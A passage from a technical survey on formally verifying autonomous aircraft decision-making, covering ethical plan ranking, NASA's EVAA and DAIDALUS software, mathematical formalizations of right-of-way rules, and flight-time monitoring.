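The journal article claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs come from the planner, and the proof takes them as given.

The planner's three suggestions do not include a climb. After the failed right turn, climbing might well have broken nothing on the list, in which case the left turn was unnecessary and breaking the rule would be hard to justify legally. The agent would still satisfy every formula, because othersViolate refers only to plans it has been offered. Such omissions are more likely because the agent is designed to send the planner the list of relevant concerns without their ranking, for privacy. The planner therefore cannot focus its search on plans that avoid the worst violations.

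The labels matter just as much. The left turn has only one, for breaking the turn-right rule, although the intruder has just failed to respond sensibly to a right turn. If the planner had also labelled the left turn with a risk of collision, its ranks would have been 4 and 2, and the agent would have gone straight to the return to base, which has a single 4 and was the plan that eventually worked. All four formulas hold under either labelling, so model checking can't show which is right.

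Dennis and Fisher acknowledged this gap in 2018, observing that Ethan and the other systems they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or relied on an "oracle" to supply it. They called this part of the problem particularly under-explored. They proposed that a separate component assess each kind of concern and that an arbiter use the resulting evidence to choose between plans. Researchers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher also saw a need for systems that can request better options when all the available ones are bad. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory were working on this for ground robots at the time.

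Such a request takes time, and Dennis and Fisher list real-time reasoning among the unsolved problems. Two light aircraft approaching head-on, each at 100 knots, would close the 2012 study's sensor range of 20,000 feet in about a minute. In the intruder scenario, the agent has to turn right, wait, consult the planner, turn left, wait again and return to base.

### Knowing when the ordinary rules have failed

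The agent concludes that its lawful turn has failed if the sensor still reports a head-on intruder after a set wait. The paper doesn't give the length of this wait, though the result could depend heavily on it. In the 2012 simulation, a right turn of less than 11 degrees took about 13 seconds. An agent that waited only ten seconds would abandon a good turn before completing it and then turn left. Since Ethan excludes plans that have already been used, the agent could not go back to the right turn while pursuing the same goal. With a long wait, the agent might recognize the failure too late to respond.

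The approach also works only if the designer has foreseen the context. Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft is always in exactly one known context, each with its own ranking. An aircraft that meets an intruder while landing is arguably in two. If one context ranks φ₂ and the other ranks φ₃, but neither ranks both, the agent cannot determine which is worse. They left overlapping and unknown contexts to future work, so the "unforeseen circumstances" in their title are unforeseen combinations of events in contexts the designer has foreseen.

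A gap in one of these lists can be dangerous. The concerns for avoiding an intruder include hitting aircraft and objects on the ground but not hitting people on the ground, which is a separate entry in the fuel scenario and ranks highest there. If the planner suggested an emergency landing in a field full of people, it would have no label for the main danger, hitting those people.

### Who checks the ranking?

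The researchers rank their general principles, from least to most serious to violate, as damage to property, damage to the aircraft itself, harm to animals and harm to people. The Rules of the Air appear only in the lists for particular scenarios, where they have rank 2. In the fuel scenario, damage to the aircraft has rank 1, so an agent would damage itself rather than fly below the legal minimum height, other things being equal. That may be acceptable with nobody on board, but a human pilot would break the height rule instead, and all three departure clauses would generally support the pilot. The scenarios also rank damage to the aircraft as less serious than damage to other property, which reverses the general order.

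In another scenario in the paper, an aircraft's brakes fail while it is lining up on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4 and damaging one's own aircraft has rank 1, and the agent turns left. The printed program has these ranks the other way round. An agent built from that listing and the published ordering would carry straight on, because it would treat a collision with a manned aircraft as the mildest violation available. The reversal is presumably a slip in the printed listing, since the researchers report that their agent did turn left. But if they had made the same slip in the working program and derived the properties from the same ranks, AJPF would still have confirmed that the agent followed its policy.

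This is why the emergency-landing check, which specified the desired outcomes, is valuable. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish properties that test whether a program implements its ethical rules correctly from properties that test whether those are the right rules. The formulas for the intruder are of the first kind, while "Land on a road only if no empty field is available" is of the second. That property would hold under any ranking, because landing in an empty field violates nothing. However, a property that required the aircraft to choose an empty road over a field with people would fail if the ranking were reversed.

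Dennis and Fisher argue that the second kind is necessary even if regulators and other stakeholders approve the ranking beforehand. Their example is a smart home they had programmed to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. During a fire in the dark, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could leave. The programmers had given the lights a value of −1 for using electricity and people's safety a value of +10. Because the lights were a means to the evacuation, the principle ruled them out, and the house did not evacuate. Each value looked reasonable, and the programmers had missed the consequence. Regulators reading a table of ranks for an aircraft could miss consequences in the same way, though Ethan's ordering is simpler to follow than the principle of double effect.

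### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California put a ranking of this kind into flight software called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). EVAA developed from a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter at the last moment to stop it from hitting the ground. NASA credits that system with saving 11 pilots. EVAA has several such monitors, each watching for a single hazard such as terrain, other traffic or the edge of permitted airspace. Mark Skoog, who led the work, kept them separate because one program covering every hazard would be too complex to certify.

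Separate monitors can call for incompatible maneuvers. For example, one may need to turn the aircraft away from traffic while another needs to keep it away from rocks in the direction of the turn. A component called the Moral Compass then decides which monitor gets control. Skoog explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that each monitor uses a set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence of not being given control, and the Moral Compass selects the monitor with the highest consequence.

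NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the order of priority as human safety, then property, then the mission. The software may let an unpiloted aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted one. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes an air collision as "loss of life" and a collision with the ground as "loss of property". It classes keeping proper separation from other traffic, which is closest to what the Rules of the Air require, as only "behavioral". Separation therefore presumably ranks below avoiding either kind of collision, as the turn-right rule does in Ethan's ranking.

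Ethan ranks plans by what each would violate, whereas the Moral Compass ranks hazards by what would happen if the aircraft ignored them. Giving control to the most serious hazard does not by itself prevent the aircraft from breaking lesser rules needlessly. For example, if turning either way would avoid a piloted aircraft but a left turn would enter forbidden airspace, the hazard ranking puts the traffic first but does not determine which way to turn. Skoog's diagram of EVAA does include a step that marks manoeuvres as non-viable according to their consequences, so the lesser hazards probably influence the choice. NASA has not published a proof for this step comparable to the one for Ethan.

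The weighting isn't fixed either. Skoog emphasized in the interview that the architecture provides a place for the rules of behavior, but that a regulator or another authority would supply their content. Hook and Skoog argue in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that having several monitors makes such rules necessary, because a switch with several positions needs some basis for choosing between them.

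EVAA went further than Ethan in testing. Flight tests of an early version on a small unmanned aircraft began in May 2017. In one demonstration, control passed between the functions for following the route, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a 600-foot obstacle. The pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of the later version, so the team relied on simulators. NASA reports that the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft, and that its forced-landing function matched or exceeded what human pilots can do by sight in rural and wilderness areas. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's report, EVAA also resolved conflicts of priority between simultaneous hazards.

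The collision and landing results measure how well individual functions work. Evaluating the Moral Compass would require cases where the functions conflict and an agreed answer for each case, and simulators cannot supply those answers. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) also evaluates a single function, assessing how well it protects the aircraft and how often it intervenes needlessly. Skoog has since taken the multi-monitor design to industry. Shield AI (2025), an American defence company, describes simulation and flight tests of a version of the design that limits what the company's own AI pilot can do.

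## 2012 to 2022: defining right of way mathematically

When Ethan's planner labels a left turn as a breach of the turn-right rule, it assumes that the rule applies, but whether it does isn't always obvious. In the United States the rule covers aircraft that meet "head-on, or nearly so", and the law gives no angle for "nearly so". Webster and colleagues had relied on a message from the sensor unit to settle this. Between 2012 and 2022, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia and their partners instead defined the terms of the right-of-way rules geometrically, using the positions and velocities of two aircraft, and then proved theorems about the definitions.

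### The text of 14 CFR 91.113

The American right-of-way rules, 14 CFR 91.113, have seven paragraphs (eCFR, *Right-of-way rules*). Paragraph (a) excludes aircraft on the water. Paragraph (b) requires everyone operating an aircraft to keep a lookout, weather permitting, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". It also forbids a pilot who must give way from passing over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". Under paragraph (c), an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all other air traffic.

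NASA formalized paragraphs (d), (e) and (f), the ones that deal with geometry. Under (d), when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, other than head-on, the one on the other's right has the right of way. If the categories differ, a fixed order applies, with balloons first. Under (e), pilots who meet head-on or nearly so must both turn right. Under (f), an aircraft being overtaken has the right of way, and the overtaking pilot must turn right to pass well clear.

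Paragraph (g) gives the right of way to aircraft that are landing, and to the lower of two that are approaching to land, but pilots may not "take advantage" of this. For example, a landing pilot may not force off the runway an aircraft that has already landed and is trying to make way. A formula for this restriction would have to represent the landing pilot's intent.

Unlike Annex 2 and the British rule, paragraph (e) does not mention a danger of collision. The section also does not require the pilot with the right of way to hold heading and speed. It does not distinguish between crewed and unmanned aircraft, although the FAA has proposed changing right of way for some unmanned ones.

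### Priority as a function

*A Mathematical Analysis of Air Traffic Priority Rules* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon, 2012) treats a right-of-way rule as a mathematical function. The function takes the positions and velocities of two aircraft, the "ownship" and the "intruder", and returns true if the ownship has priority. Each aircraft runs the same function with itself as the ownship.

They wanted such a function to be safe, effective and stable. It is safe if the two aircraft never both have priority, since neither would then manoeuvre. It is effective if exactly one of them has priority in every situation. It is stable if small errors in the data never lead the two aircraft to incompatible answers. This definition of safety does not cover whether the aircraft actually miss each other.

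No function can have all three properties in their strongest form. If small errors never change a function's answer, the answer can never switch, because any encounter can turn into any other through a chain of tiny changes. The function must then always return true, which gives both aircraft priority, or always return false, which gives neither priority, so it cannot pick exactly one. In practice, two aircraft near a point where priority switches may have slightly different position data, and each may conclude that the other has to move. The researchers address this by adding a band around the switching point in which neither aircraft has priority and both must manoeuvre.

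Their first formalization of 91.113 gives the ownship priority if it is on the intruder's right or if the intruder is overtaking it. But two aircraft can each be on the other's right. For example, one aircraft might be flying north while another, a mile ahead and a mile to its right, flies south-west on a track (direction of flight, measured clockwise from north) of 220 degrees. The second aircraft will pass behind the first. Each pilot has the other ahead and to the right, so under this formalization both have priority and neither turns. Narkawicz and colleagues observe that the wording of the regulation leaves it unclear who should give way.

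They repaired the function by going back in time. If both aircraft have flown straight, there was an earlier moment, before either reached the point where their paths cross, when exactly one was on the other's right. That aircraft keeps priority. The test for whether the intruder was on the right is simple:

vₒ · vᵢ⊥ > 0

Here vₒ and vᵢ are the velocities of the ownship and the intruder, and ⊥ turns a vector 90 degrees clockwise. The formula no longer includes the aircraft's positions. Traffic crossing an aircraft's nose from right to left must have come from its right, so in the example the south-westbound aircraft has priority.

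The repaired function is safe, and it is effective whenever the aircraft are converging, unless they are exactly head-on or on parallel paths that never meet. It fails the stability test only in overtaking, because the two tracks must line up perfectly for an encounter to count as overtaking. If the tracks differ by a fraction of a degree, the function treats the encounter as an ordinary crossing and may give priority to the overtaking aircraft.

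The researchers also designed a rule for a future system in which aircraft would keep themselves apart without controllers. If the two aircraft are in different phases of flight (climb, cruise or descent), the one with the lower vertical speed has priority. Otherwise, priority goes to the aircraft that is moving more slowly towards the other just before their closest approach. When those two speeds are nearly equal, neither has priority. This rule is safe and passes two weaker tests of stability, but it sometimes requires both aircraft to manoeuvre. It does so when two aircraft meet at right angles at equal speed, which is one of the most common textbook encounters and one where paragraph (d) gives a different result.

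### Quadrants and miss distance

The 2012 formalization of 91.113 mainly illustrated the method. In *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules* (2022), Carreño, Moscato and colleagues aimed to interpret the regulation faithfully, without trying to extend or improve it. They kept some of the earlier mathematics but redefined the main terms.

The definitions build on quadrants and horizontal miss distance. An aircraft's position and direction of flight divide the horizontal plane around it into four quadrants: Q1 is ahead and to the right, Q2 ahead and to the left, Q3 behind and to the left, and Q4 behind and to the right. Horizontal miss distance is how far apart two aircraft will be at their closest if both keep flying straight.

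If each aircraft is in one of the other's front quadrants and the miss distance is below a threshold δC, the aircraft are converging. Converging aircraft are head-on, or nearly so, if the difference between their tracks is within a threshold θ of 180 degrees. If A1 is in front of A0, A0 is behind A1, and the miss distance is below a threshold δO, A0 is overtaking A1. If each is behind the other, they are diverging and no rule applies.

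Aircraft A1 then has the right of way over A0 in two cases:

- A0 is overtaking A1.
- The two are converging but not head-on, A1 is on A0's right, and neither has yet crossed the other's path.

Without a threshold on miss distance, a purely geometric test would identify a great many conflicts. Carreño and colleagues point out that the path of an aircraft over the Mediterranean may cross that of an aircraft over Australia, but no controller would call them converging. The threshold also restores something like the "danger of collision" condition that the American head-on rule lacks. Carreño and colleagues don't fix values for δC, δO or θ, and suggest that the distance depend on the type of operation.

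### A worked encounter

Suppose aircraft A0 is at (0, 0), flying north, and aircraft A1 is at (3, 3), flying west, with coordinates in nautical miles. Both fly at 120 knots, or two nautical miles a minute.

From A0, the other aircraft is three miles ahead and three to the right, in Q1. From A1, which is facing west, A0 is three miles ahead and three to the left, in Q2. Each is in a front quadrant of the other. The time to the closest approach is

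t = −(s₀ − s₁) · (v₀ − v₁) / |v₀ − v₁|²

where s stands for position and v for velocity. With s₀ − s₁ = (−3, −3) and v₀ − v₁ = (2, 2), this gives 12/8, or one and a half minutes. By then each aircraft has flown three miles and both are at (0, 3), so the miss distance is zero and they are converging for any positive δC. Their tracks are 90 degrees apart, which is nowhere near head-on. Neither has crossed the other's path, and A1 is on A0's right. A1 has the right of way, and A0 must give way.

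The value set for θ can determine whether an aircraft must turn. If A0 still flies north but A1 comes from ahead and slightly to the left on a track of 168 degrees, they are again on course to collide. With θ set to 15 degrees, head-on covers differences from 165 to 195 degrees, so this encounter is head-on and both pilots must turn right. With θ set to 10 degrees, the range is 170 to 190, so the aircraft are converging instead. A0 is on A1's right and has the right of way, so only A1 has to act.

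If the two aircraft used different values of θ, the result would probably be tolerable, since A1 has to act under either value. The distance thresholds can cause worse problems. Suppose two aircraft are on exactly opposite tracks and will pass right side to right side, half a mile apart. With δC at one mile, the definitions class this as head-on, and paragraph (e) requires both pilots to turn right, which takes each across the other's path. With δC at a quarter of a mile, the rule does not apply and they pass without incident. The British military rule has an exception for this situation, but 91.113 does not.

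### What the machine checked

Carreño and colleagues proved six theorems in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), an interactive theorem prover. A person writes the definitions and guides the proof, and the program checks that each step follows. Unlike a model checker, which works through cases one at a time, PVS can verify a theorem that covers every position and velocity at once. Muñoz, Narkawicz and Dutle argue in *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) that the logics suited to model checking are too restricted for requirements involving the physical environment, and that theorem proving is worth the extra human labour.

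In words, the theorems are:

1. Two aircraft never both have the right of way at the same time.
2. If neither aircraft has crossed the other's path, exactly one of them is on the other's right.
3. If A0 is overtaking A1, then A1 is not overtaking A0.
4. If one aircraft has crossed the other's path and the other has not, then each is on the other's right or each is on the other's left.
5. When two aircraft are converging other than head-on, a pilot who knows that neither path has been crossed and that the traffic is on the right knows enough to conclude that the traffic has the right of way.
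6. If each aircraft is ahead and to the right of the other, and their tracks are not parallel, at least one of them came from the other's front left.

The first theorem is the most important. It holds for any non-negative thresholds, so it can't help anyone choose sensible values. For example, it is still true when δC and δO are both zero, even though no aircraft then ever has the right of way over another.

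From the fourth theorem, Carreño and colleagues conclude that once one aircraft has crossed the other's path, neither has the right of way. This follows for converging aircraft, because the definition requires that neither has crossed, but the overtaking part of the definition has no such condition. If A0 in the worked encounter starts half a mile further north and its pilot ignores the duty to give way, A0 crosses A1's path half a mile in front of A1. A moment later A1 is behind A0's right wing, in Q4, while A0 is still ahead of A1. The miss distance is about a third of a mile, so if δO is larger than that, A1 is now "overtaking" A0 and must give way to it.

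This makes some sense for avoiding collisions, since A1's pilot can see A0 but A0's pilot can probably no longer see A1, and Carreño and colleagues compare the situation after a crossing to overtaking. But it is an odd way to assign fault, because a pilot can gain the right of way by violating someone else's.

The theorems also assume that both aircraft use the same data. For example, one aircraft could be flying north while another, a mile to its right and almost on the line of its wings, flies north-west. If the second aircraft is a few feet ahead of the wing line, the two are converging and it has the right of way, but if it is a few feet behind, it is overtaking and has to give way. If their data had small errors in opposite directions, each aircraft could calculate that it has the right of way, and neither would turn. The first theorem would still be true. The 2012 impossibility result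 predicts this failure. Carreño and colleagues left stability to future work.

The position of that line is an interpretation. Annex 2 counts an aircraft as overtaking only if it approaches from behind at less than 70 degrees to the other's centreline, while the quadrants set the limit at 90 degrees. When a faster aircraft approaches on the other's right at an angle between 70 and 90 degrees, the choice of limit determines which aircraft must give way.

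### The same encounter, two answers

The 2012 and 2022 versions agree on the basic crossing, where the aircraft on the right has priority. Elsewhere they often disagree:

| Encounter | Narkawicz and colleagues, 2012 | Carreño and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks 168 degrees apart, θ = 15 | The aircraft on the right | Neither, and both turn right |
| Each on the other's right, one path already crossed | The aircraft that was on the right before | Neither |
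| Diverging | The aircraft that was on the right before | Neither |
| Overtaking from the right at a slight angle | The overtaking aircraft | The overtaken aircraft |

The last row shows the clearest error in the 2012 version, because the result contradicts paragraph (f). When the overtaking aircraft comes from the left, the 2012 function gives the right answer, but only by coincidence. The error in the first row is nearly as clear, since the 2012 definition of head-on left out the words "or nearly so".

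The regulation doesn't settle the other two rows. The 2012 paper took "converging" to mean that the distance between the aircraft is shrinking. In March 2021 Carreño and colleagues asked two aviation experts, Douglas Arbuckle and Jeffrey Minck, about convergence and divergence. If two paths cross but the aircraft will pass far apart, operational people call the aircraft "crossing", not converging. An aircraft that has already passed in front of another and is leaving it behind is not converging with it either, even if the distance between them is still shrinking. The miss-distance threshold and the condition on crossed paths both follow this usage.

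Asking practitioners was a reasonable way to choose between readings, and more transparent than building the choice into a sensor. But the choice rests on private correspondence with two people, which the paper cites without reproducing. The older reading is also defensible. Under Annex 2, an overtaking pilot must keep giving way until entirely past and clear, even if the relative positions change in the meantime. Applying this duty requires knowing how the encounter began. The 2012 function infers a little of that history from the velocities, whereas the 2022 version assigns right of way from the present situation alone.

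### What the definitions exclude

Carreño and colleagues chose to cover only the physical side of the rules. They left out aircraft in distress, landing priority and encounters between more than two aircraft, and they assumed that both aircraft belong to the same category and fly at about the same height. They also left out vertical manoeuvres, because paragraphs (e) and (f) prescribe only turns.

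Stationary aircraft are missing because a hovering aircraft's motion doesn't show whether another aircraft is meeting it head-on or overtaking it. Carreño and colleagues suppose that neither aircraft then has the right of way and that only the general duty of vigilance remains. This situation would be rare among aeroplanes, but many drones hover routinely.

The definitions also omit the permission to depart from the rules. That permission is in 14 CFR 91.3, so a faithful formalization of 91.113 does not contain it. The definitions couldn't express it anyway, because they determine who has the right of way but do not describe any manoeuvre. They can't be used to compare a lawful turn with an unlawful one or to show that neither lawful option was safe.

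The theorems hold only because of some of these omissions. An aircraft in distress has the right of way "over all other air traffic", so if two aircraft in distress meet, each has it over the other and the first theorem fails. With three aircraft, the theorem still holds for each pair but is much less useful, because all three can be required to give way. For example, if three aircraft fly towards the same point from directions 120 degrees apart, each must give way to the one on its right and has the right of way over the other.

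The restriction is defensible because mathematicians ordinarily solve the simple case first and add the rest in layers. A designer could rank distress above the geometric rules and use a further test to decide priority between two aircraft in distress. That seems feasible, but each new layer changes the function, so someone would have to prove the theorems again. The regulation provides no such test, so the designer would also be making law. The restricted version may well be enough for NASA's main intended use, a simulated pilot that follows the rules in experiments. The omitted cases, where a pilot would need airmanship, matter more for an aircraft that has to decide for itself.

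The encounter between aircraft passing right side to right side is ordinary, yet it comes close to needing a departure from the rules. A sensible pilot would fly straight on, but the American departure clause requires an in-flight emergency, and passing half a mile apart is not one. The pilot would have to argue that the encounter was never "head-on, or nearly so", and that argument is unavailable under the formal definition if δC is set to a mile.

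### Numbers for "well clear"

Neither formalization defined "well clear", the phrase that limits how a pilot may pass an aircraft with the right of way. Other groups had to define it for unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot aboard to see other traffic. According to Muñoz, Dutle and colleagues (2016), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems in the National Airspace System*, staying well clear had depended on the pilot's perception and judgement. An FAA workshop in 2009 described the task for unmanned aircraft as remaining well clear of other traffic and avoiding collisions with it. In 2011 the US Department of Defense set up a research panel to recommend a numerical definition. A committee of RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, adopted the resulting definition for DO-365, its standard on detect and avoid.

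The formula comes from TCAS II, the collision alarm in airliners. Riedel (2025) explains in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that TCAS could measure the distance to another aircraft and how fast it was shrinking, but could not predict well how close the two would pass. Its designers therefore used the time left before a collision. They also added a minimum distance, because an intruder that closes very slowly can get dangerously near before that time runs short.

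Two aircraft are no longer well clear under the formula if they are too close both horizontally and vertically. Horizontally, this means that they are within 4,000 feet of each other, or that they will pass within 4,000 feet and a quantity called modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds. For aircraft that are closing, modified tau is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

where r is the horizontal distance between them, c is the speed at which it is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. It is roughly the time until they come within the minimum distance. Vertically, too close means within 450 feet.

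In the worked encounter, A0 and A1 would stop being well clear when they were 1.9 nautical miles apart, about 40 seconds before they met. If one aircraft were instead approaching the other from directly behind, 10 knots faster, they would stay well clear until they were about 4,300 feet apart, more than four minutes before a collision.

The vertical part has no such allowance for time, because the standard sets that threshold to zero seconds. An aircraft 500 feet directly above another is well clear even if it is descending at 3,000 feet a minute. It stops being well clear one second later, when the two are nine seconds from the same height.

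*Formal Methods in the Field Air* (Dutle, 2024) reports that the panel first looked at experimental evidence, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. NASA's group then wrote down the properties a good definition should have, and began proving or disproving that each candidate had them. The definition should give the same result for both aircraft. If neither manoeuvres, there should be at most one period in which they are not well clear, so that an alert cannot stop and then return. That period should include the moment of closest approach. Larger thresholds should always give a volume that contains the volume for smaller ones, so that alerts become steadily more serious.

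Proofs in PVS confirmed that the formula has these properties. Muñoz and colleagues note that the single period and the agreement between the two aircraft hold for any threshold values, provided the two horizontal distances are equal. As with right of way, the proofs support the form of the definition but don't establish whether the distance should be 4,000 feet or 3,000.

Compatibility with TCAS had more influence on the thresholds chosen. The volume was supposed to be large enough that unmanned aircraft would not set off alarms in airliners, and small enough not to disrupt traffic. It does not fully meet the first requirement. Some TCAS thresholds are larger above 10,000 feet, and the vertical ones are larger at every altitude, so the alarm can sound while the aircraft are still officially well clear. Muñoz and colleagues proved that a suitably enlarged volume would contain the whole TCAS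 alarm region, but in flight tests the alarm still sometimes sounded before the aircraft entered the volume. The theorem assumed that both systems had the same information about the aircraft, whereas TCAS has to estimate much of it from transponder signals.

### DAIDALUS

NASA turned the definition into software called DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), the reference implementation for DO-365. It predicts when an aircraft will no longer be well clear, gives alerts at three levels (preventive, corrective and warning), and shows the remote pilot which headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes would avoid the conflict. NASA's documentation states that these predictions assume the other aircraft does not manoeuvre.

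The researchers proved in PVS that the algorithm finds exactly the times at which two aircraft would not be well clear if both fly straight. The proof covers a mathematical model that uses exact real numbers, but the working software, written in Java and C++, rounds its results. Muñoz and colleagues considered a full proof of the code exceedingly difficult, so they compared the software's results with the model's on a set of test encounters, which began with 95 difficult cases and grew as the FAA and others suggested more. Agreement on those cases is good evidence that the software is correct, but does not prove it.

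The guidance that NASA describes does not account for right of way. By default, DAIDALUS suggests the conflict-free turn closest to the current direction of flight, whether left or right, so someone using it in a head-on encounter still has to remember to turn right. The definition of well clear is also symmetrical, so an unmanned aircraft with the right of way gets the same alert as one that must give way. In the law, by contrast, "well clear" limits what the pilot who gives way may do.

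When no manoeuvre will keep the aircraft well clear, the software looks for manoeuvres that restore separation and tries to keep a set minimum distance in the meantime. If no manoeuvre achieves that distance, the software can be configured to reduce it step by step until it finds one that does or reaches the dimensions of a near mid-air collision. It counts the steps, and a higher count means less separation. The 500-foot property had no graded fallback of this kind. However, the fallback grades only distance and does not check whether the manoeuvre breaks a right-of-way rule.

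### What the thresholds keep of a pilot's judgement

Ott's *Well Clear* (2015) used a simulator to record where pilots placed the boundary of "well clear". The boundary differed between private and airline pilots and between crewed and unmanned intruders, and these differences depended on the angle of approach, the pilot's own speed and the amount of other traffic. Pilots found it easier to think of the boundary as a time in front of the aircraft and as a distance behind it.

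The formula keeps much of that last pattern. Fast traffic from ahead triggers the 35-second test a long way out, while the 4,000-foot threshold mostly determines the boundary for a slow approach from behind. The formula also keeps the idea that an aircraft that will pass at a safe distance is no concern, however fast it is coming. It drops the variation between pilots, which is arguably an improvement, since two pilots with different boundaries can disagree about whether there is a conflict. It also drops things a good pilot would consider, such as a wing that has begun to dip or an agreement with the other crew. It counts an aircraft passing 4,100 feet away as well clear but not one passing 3,900 feet away, a difference no pilot could judge by eye.

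Nor is there a single set of numbers:

| Definition | Horizontal | Vertical | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-365, original definition | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s |
| Traffic without a working transponder | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | None |
| Small drones, working definition of 2017 | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | None |

McDonough's *DO-366 Appendix-C&D Update with Consideration for New A2 RDR Values* gives the second row, and AOPA reported the third. The second definition exists largely because a drone has to find such traffic with its own radar, and a small radar's range is too short for the original definition. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, by Chen, Gill and colleagues, compared four candidates and found that their safety was similar but that the one without a time element gave better alerts. The engineering reasoning is fair, but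 a light aircraft 3,000 feet away is no less of a hazard when its transponder fails, and "well clear" has the same legal meaning in both cases.

Some of the people who wrote DO-365 also had concerns about how usable the definition was and how the system's safety compared with that of human pilots who see and avoid, according to the scope of revision C as GlobalSpec reproduces it. They objected that no formal safety analysis had been available to guide the work, and the FAA commissioned a risk panel in response. The standard has nevertheless become the accepted basis for approving equipment. An FAA order adopting an amended revision C took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*, and RTCA's *December 2025 PMC Report* (2025) already lists a revision D.

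## 2018 to 2026: from small models to working aircraft software

DAIDALUS only warns of conflicts and suggests ways out of them. An aircraft without a pilot also needs software that decides when to act on a suggestion and when to return to the route. NASA's prototype of such software is ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems), presented in 2018. It contains DAIDALUS and a formally verified module for keeping an aircraft inside or outside a boundary. NASA designed ICAROUS to run on board small drones and now also uses it to simulate air traffic over cities.

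### ICAROUS in a model checker

Humphrey and Muñoz's *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) modelled part of this software in SPIN, the model checker from the first study of 2011. It started from a known fault in which ICAROUS did not begin to follow its flight plan after take-off. The developers had added code to force it to do so.

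The Cognition module makes the decisions in ICAROUS. It has a handler for each job, such as taking off or landing, and each handler has a condition that triggers it. If several triggers are true, Cognition runs the handler with the highest priority and stops the one that was running. The SPIN model contained Cognition, the Guidance module that steers along the flight plan, and the simulator code that calls them both. It had three handlers, with landing ranked first, the flight plan second and take-off last. The model did not calculate positions, so SPIN tried one, two or three time steps for reaching each waypoint. It also left out the Traffic Monitor, which predicts when the aircraft will stop being well clear, so the model had no other aircraft.

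Humphrey and Muñoz found three errors, each only after fixing the one before. First, the take-off handler never recorded that the flight had begun, so no trigger became true again and the program kept looping. Next, the flight-plan handler restarted repeatedly and sent the same plan each time. Finally, when landing interrupted the flight plan, Cognition marked the interrupted handler as done without running its closing steps.

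The third error would matter for an aircraft that leaves its route to avoid traffic. The flight plan's trigger can become true again only after one of the closing steps records that the plan is no longer engaged. In the model, only landing could interrupt the plan, so the aircraft never needed the plan again. If an avoidance manoeuvre interrupted the plan in the same way, the trigger would stay false and the aircraft would not return to its route.

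The corrected model satisfied all eight properties that the researchers wrote. For example, the program must set the flight plan exactly once, reach the last two waypoints in order, and not register a landing before the plan ends. Unlike the 2011 study, which checked three rules of the air on a program written for the purpose, this one checked software that NASA uses, but none of the eight properties is a rule of the air.

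An experimental version of ICAROUS with the researchers' corrections passed 43 of the developers' 44 tests. The one it failed was among nine that tested interactions with the Traffic Monitor. The researchers had not traced the cause, but the result shows that a proof about some modules guarantees little about the rest.

Humphrey and Muñoz limited the waypoint property to the last two waypoints because SPIN could not finish checking a longer version. They also modelled ICAROUS as it runs in the simulator, where one module acts at a time. On a real aircraft the modules run in parallel and their messages can arrive in different orders, which sometimes makes the developers' tests fail. They left modelling this parallel behaviour for later work.

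### Monitoring a flight as it happens

A runtime monitor evaluates formulas during the flight, using sensor readings and messages as they arrive. It doesn't need a model of the software, so it works even for programs that nobody can model. However, it detects violations only once they have happened, and it gives no assurance about the next flight.

Monitors also need deadlines. A model checker can show that a program will never do something it should "eventually" do, but a monitor can't show this during a flight, because the event may still happen. A monitor checking □(departed → ◇reported) would therefore never raise an alarm before the recording ended. With ◇≤60s in place of ◇, it would raise one if a minute passed after departure without a report.

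In *Integrating runtime verification into an automated UAS traffic management system*, Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues (2021) wrote 124 formulas of this kind, with time limits on all temporal operators. In the system they studied, a drone's ground station files a flight plan with a central server, which approves the plan if it doesn't conflict with any other. The station then streams the drone's position to the server. The test ran for 42 minutes with 20 simulated aircraft, and one simulation included the hardware of a real unmanned helicopter. The monitor, R2U2, analysed the recorded data afterwards.

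Many of the formulas check whether the data make sense. If a drone is heading south-east, for instance, its latitude should fall and its longitude should rise. The recorded data often contained no faults, so the researchers inserted some. R2U2 detected the inserted faults in the examples shown.

One formula is closer to a legal rule. It requires a drone to fly only to waypoints in its approved flight plan. During the test, one aircraft deliberately left its plan and came into conflict with another, and R2U2 flagged the deviation. The server warned both ground stations, and one of them filed a new plan. But the formula has no term for why a drone leaves its plan. If the endangered drone's operator had sent it to an unlisted point to get out of the way before filing the new plan, R2U2 would have flagged that drone too.

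Hammer and colleagues preferred missed faults to false alarms, because operators stop trusting a monitor that is often wrong. Their formula for changes in air pressure, for example, is violated only if four readings in a row are out of range. They also combined many formulas into one that covers every aircraft, which cut running time by about 40% on average. The combined formula shows that some aircraft has broken a limit but not which one, so it can be used to alert a traffic manager but not to decide whether a particular pilot had a good reason to break the limit.

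### Alarms for justified departures

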